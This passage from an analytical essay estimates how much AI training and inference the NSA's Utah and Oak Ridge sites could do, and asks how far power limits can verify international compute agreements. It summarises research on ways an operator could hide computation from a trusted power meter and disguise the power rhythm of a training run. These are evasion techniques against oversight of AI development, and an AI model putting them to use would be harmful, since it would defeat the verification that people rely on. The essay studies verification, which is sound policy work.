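The agency could also use both sites for one run. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites synchronize their copies only occasionally, so they do not need the fast links found inside a data center. Parshall finds that splitting a run this way adds little computation unless there are many small sites with limited memory and slow connections. With 65 MW in Utah and 80 MW at Oak Ridge, the two sites could together perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. That is twice Grok 4's total but about a fifth of the estimate for a leading run today.

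The Oak Ridge building probably wouldn't open before late 2030, and it would have better chips by then. Computation per watt has been improving about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Four more years at that rate would raise the 100 MW case to more than 600,000 H100-equivalents, about half of what Colossus 2 has now. The commercial sites will presumably be much larger by then too.

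### What a smaller site could do

An agency can make good use of accelerators without having the world's largest model. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) measures data centers by how many GPT-4-size models they could train in a month. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting in 16-bit arithmetic, as Lee does, Utah could train three or four such models a month with 65 MW of recent chips, and about one a month at its estimated current load.

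Training a model like Llama 3 70B, for which Meta used just under 10²⁵ FLOP, would take less than a week at the present load in 8-bit arithmetic. Models of this size are well behind the leading models, but an agency could train one from scratch on material it could never send to a company.

Training an existing model further would usually make more sense than training a new one from scratch, because it needs much less computation and can add a lot of ability. The agency could start with a model that its developer has published or licensed to the government, then train it on intercepted messages, rare languages or code. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training than for the older GPT-4.5, probably because it put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model.

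That comparison covers only the final run. OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 overall once experiments are included. The scenario table also covers only the final run. An agency developing its own model would need much of its computing for experiments, so it could not devote a whole site to the final run for long. An agency adapting someone else's model would avoid most of that experimental computing.

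#### Running models instead of training them

An intelligence agency would most plausibly use accelerators to run trained models on the data it collects. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

With 77,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their 8-bit speed, the Utah site could process about 300 million tokens a second. Assuming four bytes per token, that is around 100 terabytes of text a day. The NSA was reportedly processing 29 petabytes of internet data a day in 2013, nearly 300 times as much. Much of that was video and other non-text material, but the agency would still have to filter its data with tools that need less computation before running a large model on any of it.

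Writing is less efficient than reading because the model produces one token at a time. At 10 percent of peak speed, the same chips could write about 77 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model wrote 50 tokens a second, about 1.5 million copies could run at once. Even a tenth of the site could run 150,000 copies, far more than the number of analysts the NSA could plausibly have.

Chips have improved faster at running AI models than at training them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A government with a fixed power supply therefore has even more reason to replace old accelerators if it mainly wants to run models.

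### What a limit on power rules out

Proposals for international AI agreements set limits in FLOP, so a verifier who knows only a site's power has to convert that power into FLOP. The next table shows this conversion for 90-day training runs on recent chips. The proposed bans are from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

| Training run | H100-equivalents needed | IT load | Share of Utah's 65 MW | Proposals that ban larger runs |
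|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 0.14 MW | 0.2 percent | one |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 1.4 MW | 2 percent | one |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 14 MW | 21 percent | none |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 162,000 | 136 MW | 210 percent | two |

A 65 MW power supply is enough for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP over 190 days, but not over 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would use about 0.14 MW over 90 days, far less than the error in any estimate of the Utah site's load. Their limit for further training of an existing model is stricter, at 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in three months.

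A power limit restricts training even less when runs can last longer. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW, including cooling, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. That power draw is close to the load inferred from Utah's water use. Parshall considers a two-year run realistic under an agreement that slows progress everywhere else, although runs that long are normally not worthwhile.

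Power is a better guide to whether a site is within the proposed limits on speed, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, because those limits do not depend on how long a run lasts. Using 8-bit arithmetic, recent chips need roughly 4 MW of IT load to reach the lower limit and 42 MW to reach the higher one. If inspectors could confirm that a site's computers drew less than 4 MW, they would know it was within both limits, at least until better chips came out. The Utah site draws too much power to be cleared this way.

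#### Power as a sign of a hidden site

Most research on electricity and AI agreements is about whether investigators could find an undeclared data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady load of 10 MW stands out in a utility's records, but it could also come from a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Federal statisticians have counted 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States.

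Parshall is more optimistic about detecting much smaller sites. A group of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 households, around the clock. Most businesses use far less electricity at night, so a utility could pick out such a group if the group had its own meter. Utilities already look for loads like this. BC Hydro, in Canada, looked for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity by comparing customers' meter readings with readings from the lines supplying them, and reduced the thefts by more than 80 percent.

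These methods would reveal little about the NSA's sites. Both are already publicly known to use a lot of power, and running at night wouldn't distinguish them from other data centers. Scher and colleagues expect investigators to visit a facility once its electricity use looks abnormally high, but a load of up to 65 MW would look normal at the Utah site. A foreign inspector would also find it much harder to enter a classified building than a warehouse.

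Parshall also considers accelerators hidden behind a larger customer's electricity meter, and assumes they could go unnoticed if they used less than a fifth of that customer's electricity. A fifth of Utah's estimated 30 MW is 6 MW, enough for about 3,700 H100s, which could perform nearly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP over two years. Oak Ridge National Laboratory as a whole averaged about 64 MW in 2023, so the same assumption would allow about 8,000 H100s there. Parshall excludes data centers as possible hosts because an agreement would require their owners to declare them. That is reasonable for companies, but a government might declare its intelligence sites without letting anyone inspect the machines.

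### What a meter could show about the work inside

Even if the NSA let an inspector put a trusted power meter on one of these sites, the reading would be consistent with a wide range of amounts of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows this for an operator who declares some permitted work and secretly does more. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all of these, and the meter measures only their combined effect.

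A dishonest operator can therefore do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. In simplified form, the energy limit is:

Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of the declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, but using a faster number format can make up for the lost time. If a machine spends half its time on declared 16-bit work, it can spend the other half on hidden 8-bit work at twice the speed. The hidden operations would then equal the number it could have done by running 16-bit work full time.

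Kimpson and colleagues measured the range of energy use on Nvidia's A100, an older accelerator. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could miss hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. A real operator might never reach this upper limit, because it sets every uncertain quantity to the value that helps the operator most. But a schedule they designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 41 percent. With the strictest additional checks, such as repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit fell to 5.9 percent.

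At Utah's scale, these percentages represent a large amount of training. Running at full 16-bit speed for 90 days, 36,000 H100s would perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Forty-one percent of that is about 1.1 × 10²⁶, as much as the whole training run in the first example above. Even 5.9 percent is 1.6 × 10²⁵, enough to violate two of the four proposed bans. These figures are rough because H100s may behave differently from A100s, but a large AI site's total electricity use clearly cannot show that the site has stayed within a low limit.

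#### Telling training from other AI work

A fast power meter can reveal signs of AI training that don't show up in a site's total energy use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then stop briefly to exchange results, so the site's power rises and falls about once a second. Power use is more irregular at a site that answers users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated data, the method found at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them, with false alarms 1 percent of the time.

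The researchers then tried eight ways to disguise the training. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work between exchanges to an extreme degree. Its best version hid the training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught 87 percent of the runs. In a test with a small model, training with this version also took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result.

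The public records for Utah and Oak Ridge are too infrequent for this method, which needs at least two readings a second. Bluffdale's published water figures are monthly at best, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory publishes its electricity use by the year. The laboratory's own meters record every 15 minutes, which is still about 1,800 times too slow. Someone would have to install a new meter and place it carefully, because batteries between the meter and the computers could smooth out the rhythm. An operator might install such batteries for an innocent reason, to protect the grid from sudden changes in load.

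The simulations also assume a data center where AI uses most of the power. If storage, code-breaking machines and accelerators share one power meter, the regular pattern that training produces in power use could be much fainter. Other computing work can produce a similar pattern, so a positive result would justify investigation but would not prove that training was happening. The researchers have not yet tested the method on measurements from a real data center with many GPUs.

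### New chips in an old building

A limit on a site's electrical power restricts computing less as chips become more efficient. If computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, a site can double its computing capacity about every 18 months without using more electricity. To hold capacity constant, an agreement would have to cut the permitted power by more than a third every year. A limit of 65 MW would fall to 41 MW after one year and to about 6 MW after five.

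The owner can take advantage of this by replacing the computers, without construction work or a change in the utility bills. Oak Ridge National Laboratory plans for such replacements at the Government Computing Facility, which it describes as designed for "evolving HPC systems and technical refresh".

Other evidence could fill part of this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the records of companies that supply data centers, because AI sites need many specialized parts besides the chips. For example, an order for liquid-cooling equipment for the Utah halls would be a better sign of new accelerators than any change in the power bill, though supercomputers use such equipment too. They also suggest checking a building against its design for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. This inspection would be easiest at the Government Computing Facility, before construction is finished. It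 would show what the halls could hold, but not what the owner later installed.

### Computers that the government rents

A limit on power at Bluffdale or Oak Ridge would not affect the computers that the NSA rents from companies such as Amazon. If the agency rented 50,000 accelerators from such a company for three months, the electricity they used would appear on the company's bills, combined with the electricity used for other customers.

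Plenty of computing capacity is available to rent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Researchers who study a commercial data center often cannot tell who is using it, even when they know its power, cooling and chips. Classified work would normally have to stay in facilities approved for it, which narrows the choice, but an agency training a model on public data would not face that restriction.

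To cover this kind of use, an agreement would need rules for companies that rent out computers. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would require those companies to check who their customers are.
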